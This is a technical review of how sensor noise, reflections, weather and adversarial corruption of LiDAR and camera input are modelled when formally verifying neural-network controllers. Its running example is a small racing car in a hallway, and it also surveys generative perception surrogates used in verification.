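# Modelling sensor noise and adversarial corruption in learned perception, and verifying the systems built on it

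## The closed loop and the problem of sensor noise

In an autonomous vehicle or robot, a camera or laser scanner measures the surroundings many times a second, a neural network turns each measurement into a command, and the machine moves, which changes the next measurement. Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets its requirements, for instance that a car never hits a wall. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, rule out exhaustive testing as the main method because autonomous machines face too many different situations. Engineers therefore also reason mathematically about a model of the system. That model has to include the sensor and the blur, fog, stray reflections and sometimes deliberate interference that corrupt its output.

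### A racing car in a hallway

Much of the work on this problem uses a one-tenth-scale car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) gave it the task of driving down a hallway and around a right-angle turn with a laser scanner as its only sensor. The car comes from a university racing platform formerly called F1/10 or F1TENTH and now called RoboRacer, according to *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025).

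The car's state consists of its two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. The controller receives a set of distances ten times a second and each time picks a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle is constant and the top speed is about 2.4 metres per second, so the car can travel up to about 24 centimetres on a single command.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, write a loop of this kind as three equations, in which k counts the steps:

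- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). The next state follows from the current state x and the command u. The function f is the dynamics.
- y(k) = g(x(k)). The sensor produces a measurement y that depends on the state.
- u(k) = h(y(k)). The controller h, which contains one or more neural networks, turns the measurement into a command.

For the racing car, f follows from simple geometry. With speed v, heading θ and steering angle u, the position changes at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ, and the heading changes at the rate v tan(u)/0.45, where 0.45 metres is the car's length in the model.

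The loop is closed because each command affects the next measurement. A bad scan produces a bad steering angle, which puts the car somewhere it would not otherwise have been, where the next scan may be worse. Checking the network alone on a list of scans misses this effect.

### How the sensors measure

A LiDAR scanner sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) gives the distance as d = c × Δt / 2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between emission and return. An echo from a wall five metres away takes about 33 billionths of a second. *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023) describes a unit suited to small robots, the Hokuyo UST-10LX, which scans a single plane 40 times a second out to ten metres. The scan on the racing car has 1,081 rays, but most of the controllers use only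 21 of them, spread over 230 degrees. Ivanov and colleagues limited the range to five metres because their unit was unreliable beyond that.

All of this depends on some light returning to the scanner. Walls and wood scatter a laser beam in many directions, while mirrors reflect it at an angle and glass also lets part of it through, according to *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024). When a ray bounces away from the scanner, the reading is the same as if nothing stood in that direction, so a polished metal panel one metre from the car can give the same reading as five metres of open hallway.

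A camera, by contrast, focuses light onto a grid of small detectors, each of which records how much light reached it while the shutter was open. The resulting table of brightness values contains no distances, so a network has to infer where things are from their shapes. If the camera moves during the exposure, the shapes blur, and in poor light or fog the values become closer to the same gray. Images also contain far more numbers than a 21-ray scan. For a simulated hill-climbing task called mountain car, Waite and colleagues shrank each image from 400 × 600 pixels in color to 20 × 30 in gray, which still leaves 600 values.

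The neural network that receives these numbers is a chain of simple calculations. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, writes the calculation in layer i as a(W_i y + b_i). The layer multiplies its inputs y by a table of weights W_i, adds a list of offsets b_i, and passes each result through a smooth function a, which flattens large values. For example, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The smaller racing controllers have two such layers of 64 units each and one output, for a total of about 5,600 weights and offsets. Training sets these weights and offsets, and nobody can tell how the car will behave by reading them.

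### Tests, proofs and confidence intervals

A test covers one starting point, while a proof covers every starting point in a set X₀: if x(0) lies in X₀, the safety condition holds at every later step. In the racing study, X₀ was a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway, and the condition was that the car stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. The verifier (the program that searches for the proof) runs the whole set of states through the loop and computes a region that contains every position the car could reach. If the starting set is wide, this region soon becomes too loose to be useful. Ivanov (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, therefore cut the strip into 40 slices of five millimetres and proved each one separately.

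A failed proof does not show that the car is unsafe, since the enclosure may be too loose. A single counterexample does. In the mountain car task, Ivanov meant to cover starting positions from −0.6 to −0.4 but found that from exactly −0.6, the car reached the top with too low a score. The eventual proof covers −0.59 to −0.4. Tests confined to that smaller range would all have passed without revealing the failure at −0.6.

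A handful of test runs also gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Suppose a car fails all ten of its runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method keeps every p for which this chance is at least 2.5%, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or about 31%. A car that succeeds almost a third of the time can therefore plausibly fail ten times in a row. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, has slightly different limits. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, lists Wilson intervals of 0 to 28% for no successes in ten runs and 60 to 98% for nine.

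More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. Twenty successes in twenty runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 83.2%, and telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs of each system, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The exact interval also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. This is easy to arrange in simulation. *CORE-RL* (2026), which estimates failure rates of learned controllers, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. Runs on real robots share a setup and an operator, so their results may be correlated.

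The numbers are much worse for road vehicles. Leahy and colleagues use the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways. To show from driving data alone, at 95% confidence, that it meets this requirement, an unverified fleet would have to drive roughly three million hours without an accident.

A proof avoids the sampling problem, but it covers only the model. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that a guarantee for a vision-based system carries over to the real machine only as far as the model of the sensor and scene is faithful. The racing car shows what happens when the model is not faithful.

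### Verified controllers that crashed

Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that each took 21 LiDAR rays as input, six with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with a later variant, TD3. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to increase its score. The simulated car gained points for every step without a crash, lost a few for sharp steering and lost 100 for hitting a wall. The simulated LiDAR calculated each ray's length from the positions of the walls and did not model reflections.

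The verifier proved ten of the twelve controllers safe in this clean model. It had not finished on the other two after ten hours, even with slices one millimetre wide. Waite and colleagues later describe all twelve as verified, but the published table shows ten. The team then drove the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions. They ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was.

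| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces bare |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

With the reflective surfaces bare, every controller crashed at least once. Two crashed in all ten runs, and the verifier had proved one of those two safe. Covering the surfaces cut the crashes from 48 to 11, but LiDAR faults that the team could not eliminate still caused crashes. The car, the floor and the controllers were the same in both conditions, so the dynamics model is unlikely to be the cause. The clean LiDAR model was also accurate for rays that did not reflect, with more than 90% of them coming within five centimetres of its prediction.

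The DDPG controllers accounted for nearly all of the extra crashes, although they had done about as well as the TD3 ones with the surfaces covered. The proofs provided at most weak evidence of this difference. The DDPG controllers mostly needed thinner slices, which suggests greater sensitivity to small changes in input, but a controller that later survived nine runs in ten and one that survived none had both been proved safe.

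To check the cause further, Ivanov and colleagues deleted five rays at random around the corner in the simulator. Four controllers simulated this way stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car with bare surfaces, the same four stayed safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. All four simulated rates fall inside the 95% intervals for the real ones, but this is limited support because intervals from ten runs are so wide. Still, the order of the controllers is consistent with the real results, and missing rays are clearly enough to cause crashes at about this rate. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) later reused one of the DDPG controllers, with three or five rays missing, as a test case for warning systems.

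Engineers usually model sensor noise as Gaussian, meaning small random errors scattered around the true value. A RoboRacer controller in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) learned to drive in a simulator with LiDAR noise of this type. Gaussian noise does not describe a lost ray, whose reading can jump from one metre to five in a single step. Ivanov and colleagues added measurement noise during training but still could not produce a controller that coped with missing rays.

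### An environment model followed by a noise model

If the clean model is accurate except where something corrupts the measurement, it makes sense to keep it and model the corruption separately. Waite and colleagues, whose team includes two members of the 2020 group, split the sensor function in this way:

y(k) = g_n(x(k), g_c(x(k)), δ(k))

The inner function g_c is the environment model. Given the state, it returns the measurement that a clean sensor would produce, and it comes from geometry or from a simulator. The outer function g_n is the noise model, which takes that clean measurement and degrades it. The parameter δ sets the severity, such as the amount of blur. The state appears a second time because corruption can depend on where the car is: a ray gets lost only when the car stands at certain angles to a reflective surface. (The formal difference between smooth and abrupt noise comes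 later.)

Waite and colleagues assume that the engineers know the dynamics f, the environment model g_c and their own controller h, but not g_n. The engineers have to learn g_n from recordings of the real sensor, each paired with the system's state at the time.

One reason to join two models rather than train one large network to imitate the whole sensor is that the split needs less data, because the environment model need not be learned from data. Waite and colleagues had 115 recorded drives for the racing car, and a network trained on those alone would have had to use some of them to learn where the walls are, which a formula already gives.

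The parts are also reusable. The same road model can be combined with one noise model for worn lane markings and another for fresh ones. A controller developed on the clean model can move between these roads with only a new denoiser, a network that tries to turn a corrupted measurement back into a clean one.

Finally, each network can be small enough to verify, which matters because the verifier must follow a set of states through every network in the loop. In the 2020 proofs, the neural network took up roughly a tenth of the computing time. When Waite and colleagues added a noise model and a denoiser to the same car, the networks' share rose to about 42%.

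The argument from size is probably now the weakest of the three. Akinwande and colleagues train a single network that generates the camera image from the state and a few physical conditions such as lighting. It trains in under a minute and is small enough for a verifier to analyze, so a model of the whole sensor need not be large. They still describe the verification of vision-based systems as largely open. The other two arguments, data savings and reuse, do not depend on network size, but they require an environment model that already contains everything in the scene. Waite and colleagues consider only static surroundings and leave hallways with a second car to future work.

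## Sorting degradations into smooth noise, abrupt corruption and attacks

Engineers have to decide what kind of noise they are dealing with before they train a noise model. Waite and colleagues train a generative network to output a complete degraded measurement when the noise changes gradually, and a classifier to mark individual readings as corrupted when it jumps. A generative network trained on reflected laser rays, which cause jumps, will produce distances that the scanner never reports. Attacks need different treatment again because a person chooses them, so a model based only on past recordings will miss new ones.

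### The two definitions and their defects

Waite and colleagues define both kinds of noise through the difference between the degraded and the clean measurement in state x:

Δ(x) = g_n(x, g_c(x), δ) − g_c(x)

Below, X is the set of all states, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate, which for a LiDAR scan is the largest difference in any one ray's reading.

- **Definition 1.** The noise is benign if for every ε_x > 0 there is an ε_Δ > 0 such that, for all x and x′ in X, ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε_x implies ‖Δ(x) − Δ(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε_Δ.
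- **Definition 2.** The noise is adversarial if there is a subset X_a of X such that, for all x in X and all x_a in X_a, ‖Δ(x) − Δ(x_a)‖∞ > ε_a for some ε_a > 0.

The definitions are meant to allow benign noise to be large as long as it is consistent. At dusk, for example, every pixel gets darker, but by about the same amount wherever the car is. Adversarial noise is meant to have a small region of states, X_a, in which the sensor suddenly behaves differently. As printed, neither definition captures this.

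Definition 1 puts no upper limit on ε_Δ. A scanner with a range of five metres reports values from zero to five, so Δ lies between −5 and 5 for every ray, and two values of Δ cannot differ by more than ten. Choosing ε_Δ = 10 metres therefore classifies any corruption as benign, including the lost rays that Waite and colleagues give as their example of adversarial noise. Reversing the order of the two tolerances would give uniform continuity, which rules out jumps but still allows a reading to change by four metres while the car moves one millimetre.

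In Definition 2, x can be any state in X, including one in X_a. When x and x_a are the same state, the difference is zero, which is not greater than any positive ε_a, so no nonempty set can qualify. The empty set does qualify because it has no states to check, and if the definition allows it, all noise is adversarial. Read literally, the definitions classify lost rays as benign noise and blur as adversarial noise.

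These slips matter to anyone applying the definitions to a new sensor. They do not invalidate the experiments, because Waite and colleagues sorted their noise by inspection and labelled corrupted rays with a distance threshold.

### A version that can be tested

The repair needs a maximum rate of change L and a minimum jump ε_a, and the engineers should choose both before looking at the data.

- Noise is **benign at rate L** if, for all x and x′ in X, ‖Δ(x) − Δ(x′)‖∞ ≤ L‖x − x′‖∞.
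- Noise is **abrupt with gap ε_a** if there is a set X_a, neither empty nor the whole of X, such that ‖Δ(x) − Δ(x_a)‖∞ > ε_a for every x_a in X_a and every x in X outside X_a.

No noise meets both conditions if the car can drive from an unaffected state to an affected one. The car must then cross the edge of X_a, where arbitrarily close states have noise that differs by more than ε_a. Two such states less than ε_a/L apart violate the benign condition. Some noise meets neither condition, such as a reading that drifts by four metres over a few centimetres of travel without jumping. A generative network could in principle learn such noise, but the network would have to be very steep, which would make it hard to verify.

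Suppose a ray on the racing car goes from one metre to five between two scans taken 24 centimetres apart. If the clean distance is nearly the same in both, the noise has changed by about 17 metres per metre travelled. With L = 2, the benign condition allows a change of only 48 centimetres over that distance, so this pair of scans violates it. We can't tell from the recording whether the reading jumped or climbed steeply, because there is no data between the scans. The state also mixes metres with degrees, so each coordinate needs its own scale.

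Errors in the recorded state can also look like jumps. Ivanov and colleagues note that when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in heading causes a large uncertainty in distance. If the wall is 75 centimetres to the side, the distance reading should be 4.32 metres for a ray that meets it at 10 degrees and 4.79 metres at 9 degrees. An error of one degree in the estimated heading can therefore look like almost half a metre of sensor noise.

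Engineers can also check how quickly a trained network's output can change as its input changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the weights to calculate how much each layer can magnify a difference in its input, then multiplied these limits to bound the whole network. A small product guarantees that the network is smooth, but a large one proves little because the method is very conservative. The limits they list for the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, multiply to nearly 800,000.

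### Why a continuous network cannot reproduce a jump

Suppose again that the distance measured along a ray is one metre in one state and five in a neighbouring one. A continuous function that matches both readings must pass through two, three and four metres in between. Standard neural networks are continuous, so a network trained to output the distance will produce these values for some states, even though the real scanner never does. More training can narrow the range of states where this happens but cannot eliminate it.

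Generators that turn random numbers into samples have a related problem. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that if the real data fall into separate clusters, a continuous generator has a positive probability of producing a sample that belongs to none of them. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) shows that a generator can either cover every cluster and produce some unreal samples, or produce only realistic samples and leave some clusters out. This trade-off also applies to variational autoencoders, one of the model types that Waite and colleagues suggest for benign noise. Diffusion models, which build a sample by removing noise in many steps, also interpolate between nearby clusters, though less often with more training data, according to *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode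 Interpolation* (2024).

For verification, leaving out a cluster is much worse than adding unreal samples. If the generator adds unreal samples, the verifier has to show that the car is safe even when a phantom wall appears at three metres. That makes the proof harder and may make it impossible, but a proof that succeeds still covers the real readings. Making the unreal samples rare does not help much, because a proof has to cover every output the model can produce, however unlikely. But if the generator never produces lost rays, a car that will crash can pass verification.

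A classifier avoids the in-between values by making a yes-or-no decision for each ray and replacing the corrupted ones with a fixed reading. The verifier must then follow both outcomes whenever a set of states could lead to either. Waite and colleagues report an average of 6.88 branches for the racing car, compared with 1.02 to 1.38 for mountain car under blur and contrast changes. The hallway geometry causes some of the racing car's branches. Even without a noise model, the same controller averaged about 2.8 in the 2020 proofs.

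### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Waite and colleagues use "adversarial" for abrupt natural corruption, such as a ray lost to a metal surface, even though no attacker is involved.

In most research on neural networks, an adversarial perturbation is the worst one within some size limit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Szegedy and colleagues had introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. They searched for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify every training image. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors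 in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

Waite and colleagues compare lost rays to these perturbations because both do far more damage than Gaussian noise. The comparison is only partly useful, because the digit perturbations are tiny and depend on the network under test, whereas a lost ray can be wrong by several metres regardless of the controller. A proof that a controller tolerates errors of up to ten centimetres on every ray does not cover a ray that is off by four metres.

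In security, "adversarial" means that a person is attacking the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the field as the study of attacks and explicitly excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker. By that definition, the lost rays in the hallway are not adversarial. An attack also does not have to be small or hidden, and the taxonomy includes black and white stickers on road signs. The two meanings overlap because attackers can use a worst-case search to design such stickers, but many attacks need no such search.

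The three meanings require different evidence. Recordings can show where natural corruption occurs and how often. A worst-case perturbation has no frequency, so the engineers choose a size limit and the verifier checks every perturbation within it. For an attack, the engineers must work out what someone with given equipment and access could do. The terms are clearer if "abrupt corruption" refers to the natural kind and "attack" is used only when there is an attacker.

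### Cases that are hard to sort

**Fog on a camera.** Uniform fog lowers contrast gradually, so it ought to be benign, but the repaired condition would reject it at sharp edges in the image. Suppose fog halves the contrast by moving each pixel halfway towards gray. When the car moves slightly and the edge of a dark object crosses a pixel, the clean value may go from 0 to 1, and Δ changes by 0.5 almost at once, although the fog has not changed. Since the noise model receives the clean image as an input, the condition should allow for changes in the clean image as well as in the state. The fog then counts as benign, because Δ never changes by more than half as much as the clean pixel. The condition would still reject a lost ray, because the clean distance hardly changes at the point where the ray disappears.

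*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) describes two effects of fog on a laser scanner. Fog weakens the echo from a solid object, and its droplets send back an echo of their own. Both echoes change smoothly with distance and fog density, but if the scanner reports the strongest echo, its reading jumps from the object to a point in the fog when the fog's echo becomes the stronger of the two. Whether this happens depends on the scene. The paper shows a road with a hill on one side and open space on the other, where the false readings appear only on the open side. A suitable model therefore calculates both echoes as smooth functions and then selects the stronger one.

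Real fog is also patchy, which a single severity number for the whole scan cannot represent. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (*Fog-FWL*, 2026) used a fog machine to place dense patches between a LiDAR and parked vehicles. In the hardest condition, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the rays aimed at it. Typical scanners output at most two or three echoes per ray, so the vehicle would be missing from most of those rays.

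A parked car in falling snow gets a different scan every time, so Δ is not a function of the state and neither definition applies, even when repaired. The corruption is abrupt, but it needs a random model rather than a map of where rays fail. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) scatters simulated flakes at random and computes which ones each beam hits. False returns are denser near the sensor, and *IDSOR* (2026) fits a probability distribution to this pattern using simulated rain and snow, so the fit depends on the simulator's assumptions.

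Sorting snow by severity alone can mislead, because the amount of snow in the air can be a poor guide to how hard a scan is to interpret. Yang and Bos (2026) tested five vehicle detectors in *Beyond the Snowflakes*. In their main dataset, snow made up between 0.69% and 28.34% of the laser points, and all five detectors did better in heavier snow. Falling snow was still harmful, since filtering it out improved the average score. But the vehicles in the heavy-snow scans also had more laser points on them, possibly because settled snow scatters light back better than bare paint.

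**Glare.** Stray light inside a lens causes veiling glare, a benign degradation that lowers contrast across the whole image. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) illustrates it with paired photographs. But streetlights cause sudden bursts of flare as a car passes beneath them, as in the night drives that *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) collects. Waite and colleagues classify lens flare as abrupt and suggest resetting the affected pixels to white. A camera facing a low sun may need both the benign and the abrupt model.

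A droplet on the lens is benign while it stays in place, despite its sharp outline. The test is whether the noise changes with the state, and a stationary droplet covers the same pixels wherever the car goes. It stops being benign when it runs down the glass or another one lands. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) simulates droplets by blurring the image and blending in an overlay at one of three strengths. This is probably too simple for detailed work. In *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal*, Hao, You and colleagues (2026) argue that a droplet's appearance depends on too many parameters for an explicit formula, and train on physically rendered droplets that both bend and blur the light.

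Lost rays are the clearest case of abrupt corruption, but a reflective surface can also produce a false object. If a ray travels three metres to a mirror and another 1.5 metres to a box, the scanner reports an object 4.5 metres away, behind the mirror. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara et al., 2026) documents such "ghost" points around glass in offices and on building fronts. A classifier that resets every corrupted ray to the maximum range cannot represent these points. Weather can also change which states are affected, since *Seeing is Deceiving* reports that wet roads reflect like mirrors.

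**A spoofed object.** An attacker can create the same ghosts on purpose. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone sets up a flat mirror at the roadside so that a vehicle brakes for an obstacle that is not there. Every false return is a genuine echo of the vehicle's own laser. The proposed defence looks for physical signs of reflection, but these would be the same if a builder had put up the mirror, so engineers cannot tell from the scan whether it is an attack. They have to decide in advance whether to consider attacks. If they do, the proof has to cover every position and angle the attacker could choose, however rare such mirrors are in the recordings.

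### Choosing a model

| Degradation | Sensor | Type | Suitable model | Sign that it was misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform fog, dim light or blur | Camera | Benign | Generative network with a severity setting | No single setting fits the whole image |
| Fog | LiDAR | Benign weakening plus abrupt false returns | Smooth weakening, then a choice of the strongest echo | The model puts points between the fog echo and the object, where recordings have none |
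| Snowflakes | LiDAR | Abrupt and random | Random false returns, denser near the sensor | The same rays fail in every scan from a parked car |
| Veiling glare | Camera | Benign | Generative network for contrast | White patches come and go between frames |
| Flare from a lamp | Camera | Abrupt | Classifier that resets pixels to white | Real pixels brighten gradually as the car approaches |
| Droplet on the lens | Camera | Benign while it stays in place | Generative network with a setting for each droplet pattern | The noise changes while the car and scene are still |
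| Mirror-like wall | LiDAR | Abrupt | Classifier that resets lost rays to maximum range | Corrupted rays report other distances, which suggests ghosts |
| Planted mirror or spoofed object | LiDAR | Attack | Every corruption within the attacker's means | The safety result depends on how often the corruption occurs in recordings |

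## Building the model of the clean environment

When the surroundings are simple and known, engineers can derive the environment model from geometry. Otherwise, they usually train a network on images from a simulator. During verification, this network replaces the camera and is called a perception surrogate. At every step, the verifier has to bound the network's output by computing, from a range of states, a range for each pixel that contains every value the network could produce. A good surrogate is both accurate and easy to bound, but these aims often conflict.

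### LiDAR distances from wall positions

In a hallway, the LiDAR model needs only trigonometry. Let d be the perpendicular distance from the car to a wall, and φ the angle between a ray and that perpendicular. The ray is the longest side of a right-angled triangle, so its length is r = d / cos φ. The racing car's hallway is 1.5 metres wide, so a car in the middle is 0.75 metres from each side wall. A ray at 60 degrees to the perpendicular is then 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 metres long.

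The formula applies only once it is clear which wall the ray hits. In the right-hand turn, Ivanov and colleagues have to consider four walls: the left and right walls of the hallway the car is leaving, and the near and far walls of the one it is entering. Let θ be the car's heading and α the ray's angle relative to it, so that θ + α is the ray's direction. Zero degrees points straight down the first hallway, and positive angles point left. With θ_l and θ_r as the directions of the left and right corners, the model has four cases:

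| Direction of the ray | Wall it hits | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| θ + α ≤ θ_r | Right | d_r / cos(90 + θ + α) |
| θ_r < θ + α ≤ −90 | Near | d_b / cos(180 + θ + α) |
| −90 < θ + α ≤ θ_l | Far | d_t / cos(θ + α) |
| θ_l < θ + α | Left | d_l / cos(90 − θ − α) |

(Both the 2020 paper and Waite and colleagues print d_t in the last case, which is evidently a slip for d_l.)

The ray in the example points 30 degrees left of straight ahead. It reaches the left wall only if the far wall is at least 1.3 metres in front of the car. If the far wall is one metre ahead, the ray hits it after 1.15 metres. When the verifier analyses a set of positions in which the far wall is between 1.25 and 1.35 metres ahead, either formula could apply, so it has to follow both as separate branches. Several rays can be ambiguous at once, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. This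 is one reason the 2020 verifier could handle only about 40 of the scanner's 1,081 rays.

Even a clean scan contains jumps in measured distance. Suppose the inner corner of the turn is one metre ahead of the car and 0.75 metres to its right. A ray just to the right of the corner hits the side wall after 1.25 metres, while a ray just to the left reaches the far wall after 3.13 metres. A formula with separate cases reproduces this jump exactly, which a continuous network cannot do. Near such a corner, a tiny error in the recorded position can look like almost two metres of sensor noise.

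### Images from known shapes

A geometric model of a camera is practical only if the scene consists of a few known shapes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into objects. Each object has its own picture, a mask that marks the pixels it covers, and a rule for how it moves when the state changes. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the picture of the first link rotates by the joint angle θ₁. The picture of the second rotates by its own angle and shifts to the end of the first link, by r cos θ₁ and r sin θ₁, where r is the first link's length in pixels. The model then layers the objects over the background. Where a mask is 0.25, the pixel takes a quarter of its brightness from the object and the rest from what is behind it.

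For a range of states, the method encloses each pixel between two linear functions of the rotation and shift. Every image that the renderer could draw for those states lies within these limits, so there is no learning error. Estornell and colleagues bounded color images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, which took 4.3 seconds for a pendulum and 26.2 seconds for Acrobot. They tested only movement, although the mathematics also allows changes in brightness and contrast. The bigger restriction is that someone has to divide the scene into separate objects, which is easy in these simulations and much harder on a street.

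*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) models flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. The model has the form of a neural network but needs no training, because all its weights follow from the camera's specifications and the positions of the object's corners. It first projects each corner onto the image. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a corner one metre to the side lands 10 pixels from the image's centre when it is ten metres away, and 20 pixels when it is five metres away.

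The model then checks whether each pixel lies inside the projected shape. For every edge, it calculates a number whose sign shows which side the pixel is on. The pixel is inside a convex shape if all the signs agree, which happens exactly when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum. For example, the values 3, 5 and 2 give 10 for both sums, so the pixel is inside, while 3, 5 and −2 give 10 and 6, so the pixel is outside. Ordinary network units can do this calculation because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). A stop sign needs eight of these convex shapes.

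Santa Cruz and colleagues use the resulting pure black-and-white images to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a guaranteed maximum error. They test the estimator on a grid of camera poses and find its largest error, ε. Every other pose is within a distance η of a grid point, and the limits L_g and L_e on how fast the generator and the estimator can change bound how much the error can grow between grid points. The guaranteed maximum error is (η + δ)(L_g L_e + 1) + ε, where δ allows for nearby poses that produce the same image. The guarantee requires the whole object to be in view and the real image to differ from the ideal one by no more than a set number of pixels.

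### Networks trained to draw the scene

The mountain car simulator outputs images without giving a formula for them, so Waite and colleagues trained a network to imitate it. The network takes the car's position as input, passes it through two hidden layers of 50 and 100 units, and outputs the 600 brightness values of the shrunken image. It has about 66,000 weights and biases, more than 90% of them in the last layer, where every unit connects to every pixel. A single image does not show the car's speed, so the controller receives it separately.

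The training set contained 2,000 clean images at evenly spaced positions, and a simulator can generate as many more as the engineers want. For a pixel with true brightness y and predicted brightness ŷ, training minimized −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ), which is smallest when ŷ = y. To check the network, Waite and colleagues ran a position estimator on the network's images and the simulator's images over 100 simulated drives. The two sets of estimates closely matched.

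One image per position is enough for mountain car because nothing else in the scene changes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes an aircraft system in which the same state can produce different images. The system guides a Cessna along a runway using images from a camera on the plane's right wing. The state consists of the distance from the centre line and the heading error, but the image also depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is, because the centre line is dashed.

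Katz and colleagues therefore used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator took as input the state and two random numbers between −1 and 1, so it could produce several images for one state. The training set had 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. To keep the verification manageable, the images were reduced from 200 × 360 color pixels to 8 × 16 gray ones, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

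Most verification tools could not handle the original generator's convolutional layers, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy its output. They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it then produced only images of the gaps between the dashes. This is a common failure known as mode collapse, and it would mean that the proof did not cover any view of a dash.

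To detect such omissions, they searched for the generator's closest match to each training image. As expected, the copied network produced closer matches than the collapsed one. But the check used the training images, so it does not show how closely the generator could match images of another stretch of runway.

The two random numbers also have no physical meaning. The generator often drew flawed images near the edges of their range, so Katz and colleagues restricted both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 for the verification, which excluded 36% of the possible combinations. This barely worsened the match with the training images, but nobody can translate the restriction into operating conditions. A pilot can see whether it is getting dark, for example, but cannot tell whether the current view corresponds to a random number of 0.85.

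### One image for each state

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the random numbers from their world model, a network that learns to generate what a system would observe. The model is deterministic, so it draws exactly one image for each state.

Three ordinary layers turn two state variables into three grids of 12 × 12 values. Three transposed convolutions then double the resolution to 24, 48 and 96 pixels a side. A transposed convolution spreads each value over a small patch of a larger grid and uses the same weights at every position, so it needs very few weights. The model has about 31,000 weights and offsets and produces 9,216 pixels. The mountain car network of Waite and colleagues uses more than twice as many weights and offsets to produce 600 pixels.

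Geng and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the details that affect the controller's actions. They covered one small patch of an image at a time and measured how much the controller's action changed, then gave more weight to errors in the pixels with the largest effect. A second term in the training penalizes any difference between the controller's actions on the real and the generated image. In their version of mountain car, adding this term cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. The pixel error rose slightly, from 0.0023 to 0.0029, so images with a low average pixel error can evidently still cause large errors in the controller's actions.

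The drawback is that the model becomes specific to one controller. When Geng and colleagues set the second term to 1,000 times its usual strength, the actions stayed accurate but the images got much worse. The usual strength is mild, but engineers who replace the controller should still recheck the model and probably retrain it.

Across four simulated tasks, the pixel error of Geng and colleagues' model was 3 to 17 times lower than that of a comparison GAN. The GAN's random inputs also widened the range of possible pixel values, even for a very small range of states, which made the verifier's results looser. But three of the tasks come from a simulator that always draws the same image for the same state, so there was no variation for the random inputs to represent. On the fourth task, a braking car, driving behaviour improved only slightly, with simulated drives deviating from the reference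 by 4.45% of the state range, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. Geng and colleagues also expect their model to perform poorly under large changes in lighting, which a single image per state cannot represent.
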